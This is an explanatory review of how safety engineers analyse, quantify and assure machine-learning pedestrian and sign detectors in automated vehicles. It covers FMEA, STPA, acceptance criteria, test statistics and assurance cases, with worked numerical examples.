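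A scenario unfolds over time and may contain hundreds of camera images, some of which the detector gets right. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns a detector for laser-scanner data, warns against classifying scenarios from the detector's results alone. A detection error has to pass through object tracking, the combining of data from several sensors, and path planning before it leads to hazardous behaviour.

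Engineers must also decide how broadly to define a triggering condition. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines driving models that plan a path from images and language, and measures how much sensor noise they tolerate in six scenarios. A single noise limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them. A single entry for "sensor noise" in the hazard list would therefore restrict the car where it could drive safely. Too broad a category can also hide danger, because two disturbances with the same average effect on the planned path may carry different risks if one produces severe errors more often.

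No list of scenarios can show that area 3 is empty. *CUBICS* (2026) cites research arguing that test mileage alone cannot provide the evidence, so engineers organise tests around scenarios and how often each occurs. It adds that these methods still have difficulty with rare and unknown scenarios, and with conditions of use that change over time.

### Working through the possible errors

Engineers can follow the causal model in either direction. In an inductive analysis, they list the possible weaknesses of a model and work out which errors and hazards these could cause. In a deductive analysis, they begin with a failure seen in testing and look for its cause. Burton recommends both and gives part of an inductive analysis for a pedestrian detector. Four of its rows appear here in simplified wording.

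| Wrong output | Model insufficiency | Cause | Measure in development | Measure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification, too little oversight | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| Missed pedestrian | Poor robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training | Robustness certificates |
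| Wrong class | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification, too little oversight | Balanced training set | None listed |
| False detection | Poor generalisation | Conditions differ from those in training | None listed | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

Generalisation is the ability to handle inputs that were not in the training set. Robustness is the ability to give the same answer when an input changes slightly. In adversarial training, developers train the model on images they have altered to mislead it. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the output.

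The first row applies to the low-sun accident. It lists a balanced training set as the development measure, and the metric is the share of the operational design domain that the data cover. Suppose the developers describe that domain with four kinds of light, three kinds of weather and five distances. That makes 60 combinations, so images of 54 of them give 90% coverage. If low sun is not among the four kinds of light, coverage could reach 100% without any images of low sun. The metric only compares the data with the developers' description of the domain, so it cannot show whether that description is missing something.

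During operation, the measure is to compare the model's output with other sensor data, and the metric is diagnostic coverage, the share of errors that this comparison detects. Missed pedestrians are usually harder to catch at this stage than false detections, because software can check a box the model has drawn but needs separate information to find a person the model missed. Burton concludes that developers may have to train the model to miss fewer people even if it then produces more false detections, which filters can remove.

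Developers face the same choice when they set the confidence threshold a detection must meet before the car acts on it. A high threshold reduces false detections but misses some real people. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* calls for a second target because a target for wrong detections alone does not limit missed objects, which can be the more dangerous error.

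The quality of such a table depends on the judgement of the people who fill it in. It shows that a balanced training set is a sensible response to poor generalisation, but not how many misses this will prevent. Burton acknowledges the limitation and asks researchers to show that a proposed measure reduces safety-related failures as well as improving some property of the model.

### Why one missed image is seldom enough

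A camera that takes 30 images per second gives the detector many chances to find the same person, so a single miss rarely matters, but missing the person in many images in a row can be fatal.

For example, a car might be travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian standing in its lane comes into view 40 metres ahead. Braking hard at 8 m/s², the car needs 13.9² / (2 × 8), or about 12 metres, to stop. If the software and brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers another 7 metres first. That leaves 21 metres for detecting the pedestrian, which the car travels in about 1.5 seconds. At 30 images per second, the detector can miss the pedestrian in 45 images in a row and the car will still stop just in time. If it misses 55 in a row, the car hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h.

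An average error rate does not show this difference. Two detectors could each miss 10% of all pedestrian appearances in a series of images, one by missing each pedestrian in every tenth image and the other by missing the same one of ten pedestrians in every image. The first is almost harmless, because tracking software, which links detections from one image to the next, can keep track of a person for a few images without a new detection. The second endangers one pedestrian in ten, because the tracker has no earlier detection of that person to carry forward.

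Learned errors tend to come in runs because consecutive images look almost the same. The sun, for example, does not move noticeably in 1.5 seconds. A network that misses a person in one image is likely to miss the same person in the next. If each miss were independent and had a probability of 10%, the chance of 45 in a row would be 10⁻⁴⁵, but the actual chance is higher. Engineers therefore cannot calculate the probability of a long run from the error rate for single images and have to measure runs in recorded or simulated drives.

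Scattered misses can also be dangerous if the rest of the system handles them badly. If the car releases its brakes whenever the detector loses the person, several short gaps may together cause a collision. The safe number of misses depends on the car's speed, its distance from the person, the brakes and the tracking software, so a limit that suits a car park would be wrong for a main road.

Burton builds this into the requirement for the example detector, which must correctly detect each pedestrian within the critical range often enough in any sequence of *N* images to avoid collisions. Developers choose *N* for the application. The same reasoning applies to execution faults, so when Qutub and colleagues simulated stuck memory bits, they counted false objects that persisted across many images.

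### Searching the training pipeline

The causal model traces a hazard back to a cause such as unbalanced data, but it does not show which step of the developers' work went wrong. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues at the self-driving company Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland address this in *The ML FMEA* with a method from manufacturing called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, a team goes through a product or process step by step and lists what could go wrong, why, and with what effect. The researchers treat training as a production process with eleven steps, from requesting, collecting, checking and preparing data to training, releasing and monitoring the model.

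The low-sun weakness could enter at several of these steps. The team that requested the data may not have asked for images from different times of day, so the researchers suggest that each request specify the season, place, time and weather where these matter. The drivers may have collected something other than what the team intended. Later, validation on an unrepresentative test set may have made the network seem more reliable than it was. The analysis also covers causes unrelated to the choice of scenes. If the camera and laser scanner record at slightly different times, for example, their data do not match, and a network may learn from the mismatch.

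The team rates each possible failure for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. It multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. On the 1-to-10 scales common in industry, a data request that omits low sun might score 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 8 for detection, giving a risk priority number of 320.

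Multiplying the ratings can rank a rare but deadly failure below a moderate one. A failure rated 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, while one rated 4, 4 and 4 scores 64. Some of the remedies suggested in the published template are also weak. For poorly chosen input features, the remedy is to document the changes made to the data, which helps people find a mistake later but does not prevent it. Schmitt and colleagues leave a worked demonstration of the benefits to future work. For now, the template is useful mainly as a checklist that safety assessors will find familiar.

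### Starting from the brake command

An FMEA starts with individual steps or parts, and can overlook accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the commands that control the vehicle. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) explains that STPA covers design errors, interactions between components and human decisions as well as broken parts. It therefore suits cases like a missed pedestrian, where nothing in the car is broken.

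Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, divide the method into five steps. Engineers define the accidents they want to prevent, draw the control loops, identify unsafe control actions, find out how each could arise, and derive safety requirements. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which for the brake command are as follows:

- The system does not brake although a pedestrian is ahead.
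- The system brakes hard on an empty motorway with another car close behind.
- The system brakes too late.
- The system brakes but releases the brakes too soon.

The engineers then look for possible causes of each hazard. The car may not brake because the detector missed the person, because the tracker discarded a correct detection, or because the driver had switched the system off. Several misses in a row could make the car brake late, and a gap in the detections could make it release the brakes too early. The analysis therefore includes timing from the start, which a list of wrong outputs does not.

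STPA may not trace a hazard back far enough when the cause is in a trained model. Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learning components, and only two modelled the development process as well as operation. An analysis of operation alone can show that the detector missed someone, but not that the developers had collected the wrong images.

DeepSTPA extends the ordinary analysis with control loops for the stages of development and for the layers inside the network. In a trial on an emergency braking system that learns by trial and error from rewards, the ordinary analysis found that the learned component might not give the correct braking signal. With the added loops, the analysis also identified an incomplete reward function, wrong training settings and a network layer that discards too much detail as possible sources of the hazard.

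The researchers rated DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than STPA, but also more complex and expensive. The comparison is weak evidence because they made the ratings themselves and took the STPA results from an earlier analysis of a simpler braking system. They also call the result unsurprising, since an analysis with more control loops will find more unsafe actions. It is still unknown whether the additional findings would prevent accidents. The cost matters too, because *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes even ordinary STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts.

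A team can combine these methods. It can use STPA to establish that late braking is dangerous and that several missed detections in a row could cause it. It can then use the causal model to connect the missed detections to low sun and poor generalisation, and the FMEA to find the data request that didn't ask for evening data.

### Ranking weaknesses by risk

Developers who have found many weaknesses need to decide which to address first. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) ranks five general limitations of the networks that interpret camera images in automated cars. It first assesses each limitation as a safety hazard, rating its severity, exposure and controllability under ISO 26262. It then assesses each as an opportunity for an attacker, combining the impact of an attack with its feasibility under the cybersecurity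 standard ISO/SAE 21434.

| Limitation | Safety hazard | Risk from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The network misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | High |
| Poor robustness | Small or deliberate changes to the input mislead the network | High |
| Poor efficiency | The result arrives too late for braking or steering | Medium or low |
| Poor explainability | Developers cannot find hidden weaknesses | Medium |
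| Poor plausibility | Impossible outputs, such as false obstacles, lead to wrong manoeuvres | Medium |

The researchers' main concerns were poor generalisation and poor robustness. The weakness in low sun is a case of poor generalisation, for which they recommend more varied training data and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They consider poor explainability not directly hazardous, but it makes other weaknesses harder to find. They judge that poor plausibility affects safety relatively little and is a greater concern for security.

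The ranking depends on debatable assumptions. Pavlitska and colleagues state that they set the risk levels using their own judgement, not accident data or the views of several experts. Their treatment of the driver also seems inconsistent. For implausible outputs, they assume that a driver might regain control, but for poor robustness, they assume that no driver is available in a car with Level 4 automation, which handles its own emergencies. If they also assumed no driver for implausible outputs, controllability would be one point worse, and implausible outputs could receive a higher safety grade.

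They also apply the ISO 26262 ratings to weaknesses of a correctly running network, although that standard covers malfunctions. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that a perception component with the low grade of QM can still fail to identify road objects under specific conditions and so create a hazard. A team that uses the ranking to plan its work should therefore still examine low-ranked limitations in the scenarios its cars will meet.

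## How low must the error rate be, and how is that shown?

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 sets a maximum error rate for pedestrian detectors. Developers have to work one out from the risk society accepts, the number of pedestrians the car will meet and the errors the rest of the system can catch. They then have to show, with a limited number of tests, that the detector does not exceed this rate on the road.

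### The safety contract

Burton writes the requirement as a contract. Let *M* be the ML system, *A* the assumptions about the car and its surroundings, and *G* the guarantees that the system's output must meet.

For every input *x*: if *A*(*x*) holds, then *G*(*x*, *M*(*x*)) holds.

For a pedestrian detector, the assumptions might be that the camera lens is clean and the car is travelling below 50 km/h. The guarantee might be that the system locates every pedestrian within 40 metres to an accuracy of 20 centimetres. If mud covers the lens, the contract's guarantee no longer applies, so developers need separate evidence that the assumptions hold on the road.

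A guarantee can allow some deviation from the correct answer *y*. It can also limit the number of errors in a row, or require the detector's confidence values to match its performance, so that about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

No realistic detector meets its guarantees for every input. Burton therefore replaces "every input" with a probability. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that input *x* occurs in the operational design domain (ODD). The system is acceptably safe if:

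(sum of *P*(*x*) over inputs where *A* and *G* both hold) ÷ (sum of *P*(*x*) over inputs where *A* holds) ≥ *AC*

*AC* is the acceptance criterion, here the lowest acceptable probability that the system meets its guarantees. If *AC* is 99.9%, the system may fail on up to one input in a thousand, weighted by how often each input occurs.

An average over the whole ODD can hide a dangerously high error rate in one condition. If low sun makes up 0.05% of inputs, a detector could miss every pedestrian in low sun and still meet a criterion of 99.9%. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend dividing the overall criterion into measurable targets for each class of scenario. A separate target for low sun would reveal these misses.

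### From test results to the road

Nobody can calculate the left side of this condition for a real car, because nobody knows how often every possible scene occurs. Developers instead use a measured failure rate, λ:

λ = (tests in which *A* holds and *G* fails) ÷ (tests in which *A* holds)

They then check whether 1 − λ ≥ *AC*. This calculation weights every test equally, so the result matches the failure rate on the road only if the tests contain each condition about as often as the ODD does.

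Suppose that a detector fails in 0.1% of daytime tests and 4% of night tests, and that night scenes make up 1% of the test set but 5% of actual driving.

- Test set: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 4% = 0.139%
- Operation: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%

The failure rate on the road is more than twice the rate measured in the test, although the network is the same and every test result is correct. If the limit were 0.2%, the detector would pass the test but exceed the limit on the road.

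Developers who know the share of night driving can correct the average by weighting the two rates accordingly, but the night rate itself remains uncertain because so few tests were done at night. In a set of 30,000 tests, 1% is 300 night scenes, and a 4% failure rate means 12 failures. With so few failures, the true night rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%, which puts the overall rate in operation between roughly 0.2% and 0.45%. Developers also cannot weight for a condition that nobody recorded. If images are labelled only "day" or "night", developers cannot tell how many of the daytime images show low sun.

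Burton wants tests both to represent the ODD and to be capable of revealing failures, but these aims conflict. A random sample of traffic contains few difficult scenes, while a collection of difficult scenes gives a failure rate far above the one on the road. Developers can use both kinds of test if they keep the results separate and estimate the overall failure rate only from the representative tests or from properly weighted results.

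Developers want to guarantee that the car avoids collisions, but during development they usually measure a property such as recall, the share of pedestrians that the detector finds. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate the assurance gap. More tests reduce the part of this gap that comes from chance, but they do not show that high recall prevents collisions or that the test scenes resemble the road. To show that, developers need arguments about causes, such as an analysis of which misses make the car brake too late.

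### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

In Burton's formula, the acceptance criterion is a probability for the ML system. ISO 21448 defines the term more broadly, as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". It defines a validation target as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met" (both quoted in Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*).

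According to *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance*, the criterion is often a number of deaths, injuries or damage events in a given time or distance. The validation target is the number of hours or kilometres that developers must drive to show the car meets the criterion. For a trained model, a target can also be a test score, such as a minimum recall at dusk.

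Developers need to justify the level of risk they choose. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the rationales that ISO 21448 offers, each of which requires a benchmark. One is a positive risk balance, meaning the system prevents more harm than it causes. Another requires the system to be at least as safe as comparable systems already in use. Developers may also argue that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonable, or compare it with the natural death rate.

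ISO's worked example concerns an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. The benchmark is the average distance *B* that human drivers travel between rear-end collisions:

*B* = (distance travelled by all vehicles in a year) ÷ (rear-end collisions in that year)

If vehicles in a country travelled 600 billion kilometres and had 300,000 such collisions, *B* would be 2 million kilometres. The system must not brake needlessly more often than once in that distance, and developers can tighten this limit with a safety factor. The benchmark is strict in that needless braking does not always cause a collision, but lenient in that emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision that human drivers cause.

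ISO's example uses the Poisson distribution to turn this limit into a test distance. The distribution describes how many events occur when they are independent and have a constant average rate. If a system brakes needlessly once every *B* kilometres on average, the probability that it never does so in τ kilometres is e^(−τ/*B*). This probability falls to 5% when τ is about 3*B*. Developers who drive 6 million kilometres without needless braking can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the system meets the limit.

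This result covers only needless braking, so a system that never braked would pass. Betschinske and colleagues therefore repeat the whole derivation for each kind of hazardous behaviour, and missed pedestrians need their own benchmark and target.

The required distance grows as the harm becomes rarer. If the benchmark were one fatal accident in 500 million kilometres, the same calculation would require 1.5 billion kilometres without one. Betschinske and colleagues note that targets derived this way are not feasible for higher levels of automation. They reviewed methods for reducing the distance and found substantial shortcomings or missing steps in all of them, but they also found no alternative that could fully replace road tests. They quote a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests about as much test driving for Level 3 cars as for current Level 2 cars. The driver supervises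 a Level 2 car throughout, while a Level 3 car drives itself until it asks the driver to take over. If developers follow that suggestion, most of the evidence that a Level 3 car is safe will have to come from sources other than distance driven.

ISO 21448 is also unclear about what to count. Putze and colleagues note that it never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several of its central definitions use the term. The standard defines an acceptance criterion in terms of harm to people, but also applies it to hazards and to hazardous behaviour. One team might therefore count collisions while another counts every needless braking, and their results for the same car would differ greatly. Putze and colleagues propose defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard. Until the standard makes clear what to count, developers have to state which event each of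 their rates refers to.

### Failures per hour and errors per image

The numerical targets in ISO 26262 apply to random hardware failures. For a function with the highest grade, ASIL D, the limit is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, as *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) notes. Engineers usually express it as 10 FIT, where one FIT ("failure in time") is one failure in a billion hours. The limit for ASIL B and C is 100 FIT.

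A detector that processes 10 images per second processes 36,000 in an hour. If a pedestrian is visible in every image and the detector misses the pedestrian in 1% of them, it makes 360 errors an hour. This rate can't be meaningfully compared with the ASIL D figure, although it is numerically 36 billion times as high.

The hardware target covers failures that violate a safety goal, such as the car not braking when it must, and missing a pedestrian in one image seldom causes such a failure. The car in the earlier stopping-distance example could miss the pedestrian for 1.5 seconds, or 15 images at this rate, and still brake in time. The 360 misses might all be isolated gaps that the tracking software fills in, or they might include 36 seconds in which the detector fails to detect the same person.

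The number of pedestrians a detector misses per hour also depends on how many it encounters, whereas hardware can fail during any hour of operation. The detector therefore makes more errors per hour in a city centre than on a motorway, even if its error rate per pedestrian is the same. ISO states that the hardware target excludes nominal performance, so the target does not cover learned errors.

Engineers can divide a hardware target among components. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a control unit with a failure rate of 3 FIT, which leaves 7 FIT of the 10 FIT target for the other hardware. But *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software because it fails systematically, not at random.

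The paper argues that a target still makes sense for a trained model, because systematic errors also contribute to the overall failure rate and developers can estimate how often the inputs that cause them occur. It proposes starting from a target for the whole safety function and deriving the model's target from it using a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine.

A failure rate per encounter with a pedestrian suits a detector better than a rate per hour or per image. Functional safety already rates some systems per use. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives both the hourly scale and the scale for rarely used systems, which runs from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹ failures per use. To convert an hourly rate to a rate per encounter, developers need to know how often encounters happen. Suppose the acceptance criterion allows the car to fail to brake for a pedestrian once in 10 million hours,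 and a pedestrian steps into its path once every 10 hours. The car then has a million such encounters in 10 million hours, so it may fail in one encounter in a million.

These figures are hard to get, though the conversion is easy once developers have them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists the relation between probabilities in machine learning and in safety engineering as an open issue, because developers have to translate a model's performance on a dataset into the performance of a system in operation.

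### Errors left after a monitor

The detector itself does not have to reach one failure in a million encounters if a monitor, such as a comparison with radar data, catches some of its errors. If the monitor catches a share *c* of the errors (its diagnostic coverage) and the car responds safely and in time to each of them, the remaining failure rate is:

λ(remaining) = λ(model) × (1 − *c*)

If a monitor with 99% coverage catches 99 of every 100 model failures, a model that fails in one encounter in 10,000 leaves one uncaught failure per million encounters. Without the monitor, the model would have to fail 100 times less often to reach the same rate.

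Coverage depends on the type of error, so Burton sets a separate target for each type. Suppose a detector produces false detections in 2% of scenes and misses a pedestrian in 0.2%. If a filter removes 95% of the false detections but nothing catches the misses, false detections remain in only 0.1% of scenes, and misses go from a tenth as common as false detections to twice as common.

The formula gives the right answer only if *c* is the monitor's coverage of the errors the model makes on the road. Developers sometimes have only the monitor's general success rate. Using that rate as *c* assumes independence, meaning that the monitor works as well when the model fails as when it doesn't.

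Suppose a second camera network checks the first and finds 99% of all pedestrians. Both networks perform poorly in low sun, so the second finds only half of the people the first one misses. If the first network misses a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 encounters, developers who assume the networks fail independently would expect both to miss in one of every million. The actual rate would be one in 20,000, which is 50 times higher. A radar sensor is less likely to fail in the same scenes as the first network, but developers have to test whether it does.

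ISO 26262 has a comparable figure for hardware, the single-point fault metric. It measures the share of the hardware's failure rate that comes from faults that cannot directly violate a safety goal, because a safety mechanism covers them or because they are harmless. Texas Instruments (2020) gives the minimum for ASIL D as 99%. Developers cannot apply this figure to the model, because memory checks do not detect learned errors.

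### How many tests are enough

If a model fails with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%. For small *p*, it is approximately:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in at most one encounter in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 encounters in total to make the same claim. If a pedestrian steps into a car's path once every 10 hours, 30,000 encounters take 300,000 hours of driving. Developers can stage encounters on a test track or simulate them, but they have to argue that these encounters represent the ones on the road.

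Showing that the monitor works can take even longer. To support a claim that it catches 99% of the model's errors, developers must observe about 300 errors, and the monitor must catch all of them. A model that fails once in 10,000 encounters takes about 3 million encounters to produce that many. Developers can provoke errors on purpose, for example by darkening images, but the monitor may catch those more easily than natural ones.

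A camera recording 10 images per second produces 30,000 images in 50 minutes, but consecutive images look almost the same, so they are not 30,000 independent tests. If the recording shows 50 pedestrians, it provides closer to 50 tests. With no failures, the upper bound on the error rate is then about 6%, rather than the 0.01% that 30,000 independent tests would give. Even the 50 pedestrians share the same street, weather and time of day, so a drive on a bright afternoon gives no evidence about dusk, however many pedestrians it includes.

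By the same reasoning, nobody could demonstrate by driving that hardware meets the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, because that would require 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous operation. Engineers can instead add up the failure rates of the hardware's components, but this does not work for a trained model, because its weights do not fail separately.

### What one failure does to the evidence

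The rule of three ignores anything developers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate was beforehand, and updates it with the test results. However, developers can rarely justify a complete prior. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, which specifies only a few beliefs, considers every prior that agrees with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives.

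They applied it to a safety monitor that either allows or overrides the path a self-driving car has planned. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by not intervening when it should (a false negative). A detailed log records the type of each failure, while a coarse log records only that a failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad calculated how much this difference matters for a claim with 95% confidence. They assumed that assessors were already 90% confident that the monitor failed in no more than about one in 9 billion classifications.

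Both logs gave the same result as long as the monitor never failed, but very different results after a single failure. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct classifications before it failed. To regain 95% confidence, the assessors then needed roughly 10 billion further failure-free classifications with the coarse log and about 10 trillion with the detailed log. At 10 classifications per second, that is about 32 years of operation with the coarse log and 32,000 years with the detailed log, which would be spread across a fleet of cars.

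The reason is in the formulas for how probable the observed results are. Let *p* be the probability of a needless intervention and *q* that of a missed one. For one missed intervention in *n* classifications, the probability is proportional to:

- Coarse log: (*p* + *q*) × (1 − *p* − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹
- Detailed log: *q* × (1 − *p* − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹

A sceptical assessor may believe that when a good monitor fails, it almost always does so by intervening needlessly, so *q* is almost zero. Because the detailed log shows a missed intervention, the assessor concludes that the monitor is probably not good. With the coarse log, the failure could have been a needless intervention, so the assessor has less reason to doubt the monitor.

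The figure of 10 trillion also depends on the assessors' belief that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. If they could set a minimum only for the two types together, *q* could be exactly zero for a good monitor. A single missed intervention would then reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of later success could raise it again.

Developers whose logs don't record the type of each failure can still make a cautious claim. Salako and Muhammad show that these developers should calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest result. For two failures, the combinations are two needless interventions, two missed interventions, or one of each. It is better to record the type of each failure from the start.

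These are theoretical worst cases, not observations of a real monitor, and Salako and Muhammad do not derive the failure rates from ASIL D or link them to accidents. They also assume that each failure in the log is labelled correctly. That is difficult after an intervention, because if a car brakes and there is no collision, nobody can see whether there would have been one without the braking. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened, and the simulation can be wrong.

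The researchers also allowed for the possibility that successive classifications are not independent. As a run without failures grew longer, the assessors' worst-case confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero. Such a run can mean that the monitor is reliable, or that driving conditions have stayed easy for a long time. The more the assessors doubted independence, the lower their confidence was. Collecting more of the same data therefore cannot replace testing in different conditions.

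### Doubts about a measured recall

Developers can also try to express doubts about the test itself as a number. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, did this with subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain beliefs. It describes what someone thinks of a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. After *r* successes and *s* failures, they are:

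*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

With no tests, *u* is 1, which *CUBICS* calls a vacuous opinion. Each test reduces the uncertainty. The three numbers also define a probability distribution for the true success rate, which developers can use to calculate a confidence interval.

Herd and Burton trained a network to classify German traffic signs. They concentrated on signs for construction sites, because an automated motorway system would have to hand control back to the driver there. The network recognised 470 of the 480 test images of these signs, a recall of 98%. The formulas give *b* = 0.975, *d* = 0.021 and *u* = 0.004.

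They then reduced the belief to account for weaknesses in the evidence. One was calibration, or how well the network's confidence values matched its actual accuracy. Another was the data coverage of the ODD. If *b*₂, *d*₂ and *u*₂ describe the trust in one of these factors, the new values for recall are:

*b*(new) = *b*₂*b*, *d*(new) = *b*₂*d*, *u*(new) = *d*₂ + *u*₂ + *b*₂*u*

Any uncertainty about calibration or coverage therefore makes recall uncertain too. Herd and Burton measured the calibration but assumed several values for data coverage to see how the result would change. They recommend using the lower end of the interval as a cautious estimate.

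| What the estimate takes into account | Cautious estimate of recall |
|---|---|
| Measured recall only | 98% |
| Number of test images | 95.6% |
| Calibration as well | 94% |
| Data coverage of 99% as well | 91% |
| Data coverage of 90% as well | 70% |

The first reduction accounts for ordinary sampling error, and it seems slightly too large. Herd and Burton describe their interval as a 95% interval, but it matches a 99% interval for their distribution. A 95% interval would start at about 96.2%.

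The later reductions depend on the rule for combining beliefs. Including calibration raised *u* from 0.004 to 0.01, which has the same effect as testing about 200 images instead of 480. A data coverage of 90% has the same effect as testing only about 16 images. The size of this penalty does not depend on how the network performs in the missing conditions, so 70% is far too pessimistic if the missing 10% are easy scenes, but may not be pessimistic enough if they are the scenes with low sun and such scenes are common on the road.

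A larger test makes the measured value look more certain without removing these doubts. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same formulas to a network that detects traffic cones. The network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%, and the formulas gave an uncertainty of only 0.0008. The researchers added more uncertainty by hand because they might not know enough about the quality of the dataset.

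Herd and Burton conclude that single figures such as recall tend to overestimate a model's performance. Their experiment shows this only within subjective logic, because they did not compare the 98% with the network's recall on real roads. They say further empirical work must establish how well the resulting distributions capture actual statistical uncertainty.

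## How is a perception network assured?

Developers assure a perception network by combining requirements, data, test results and run-time checks into an assurance case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Few complete examples are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses a radar and a camera to avoid hitting pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and anyone can download its code, training images and safety documents.

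### The six stages of AMLAS

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method for building a safety argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method's six stages using the example of a network that finds stop signs.

| Stage | What the developers do | Stop-sign example |
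|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Work out what the vehicle's safety requires of the component | Detect the sign in 95% of images in which one is within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Translate this into measurable requirements on the model | Reach a mean average precision of 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Remove German signs that do not exist on UK roads |
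| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, choose one and record the reasons | Choose the best balance between missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that played no part in its development | Add images that combine fog, low light and partly hidden signs |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model on the vehicle's computer and test it there | Repeat the tests after compressing the weights |

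For each stage, developers fill in a template that links claims to evidence. In the data stage, they claim that the data are sufficient and support this with evidence that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. If a test fails, they return to an earlier stage. The argument holds only if they have already identified the vehicle's hazards correctly. For SMIRK, that means identifying them under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

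Stages 2 to 5 are necessary because the trained model may be wrong. If developers were worried only about execution faults, they could treat the model as the definition of correct behaviour and check that the computer reproduces it. Stage 1 would be much the same for any component, and stage 6 concerns both inaccurate models and execution faults.

The step from stage 1 to stage 2 is hard to justify. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. A network could score 0.90 and still find fewer than 95% of the signs, so developers have to show separately that the score guarantees what the vehicle needs. Another requirement in the example limits false stop signs to less than 1% of images. At 30 images per second, that would still allow a false sign about every three seconds, unless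 later software filtered it out.

Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics among their open questions. They also report applications of AMLAS to sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts. These projects are evidence that people can use the method, but they do not show that it prevents accidents.

### From a vehicle requirement to a limit on missed images

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, work through this translation for an automated car in a British town. They start with a requirement on the whole vehicle, which must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. This requirement would apply even if the car contained no machine learning. From it they derive five requirements on the detector:

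- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it.
- It must not miss a pedestrian in more than one of five images.
- It must locate each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres.
- It must perform this well in every situation within the operational design domain (ODD).
- It must also do so when certain other components have failed or worn out.

Gauerhof and colleagues base the 50 metres on the distance the car needs to stop. They estimate this at about 50 metres, assuming a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that removes 20 km/h every second on a damp road. But braking at that rate takes three seconds and 25 metres, so the requirement leaves another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, before the car must start braking.

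The software that receives the detections ignores changes that last for a single image, and the limit of one missed image in five depends on this. The requirement about worn components covers damage such as a scratched camera lens. A scratch is a hardware defect, but it alters the input *x*, and the computer can still run the model correctly on the altered image. Developers can therefore prepare the model by including images affected by lens scratches in the training data.

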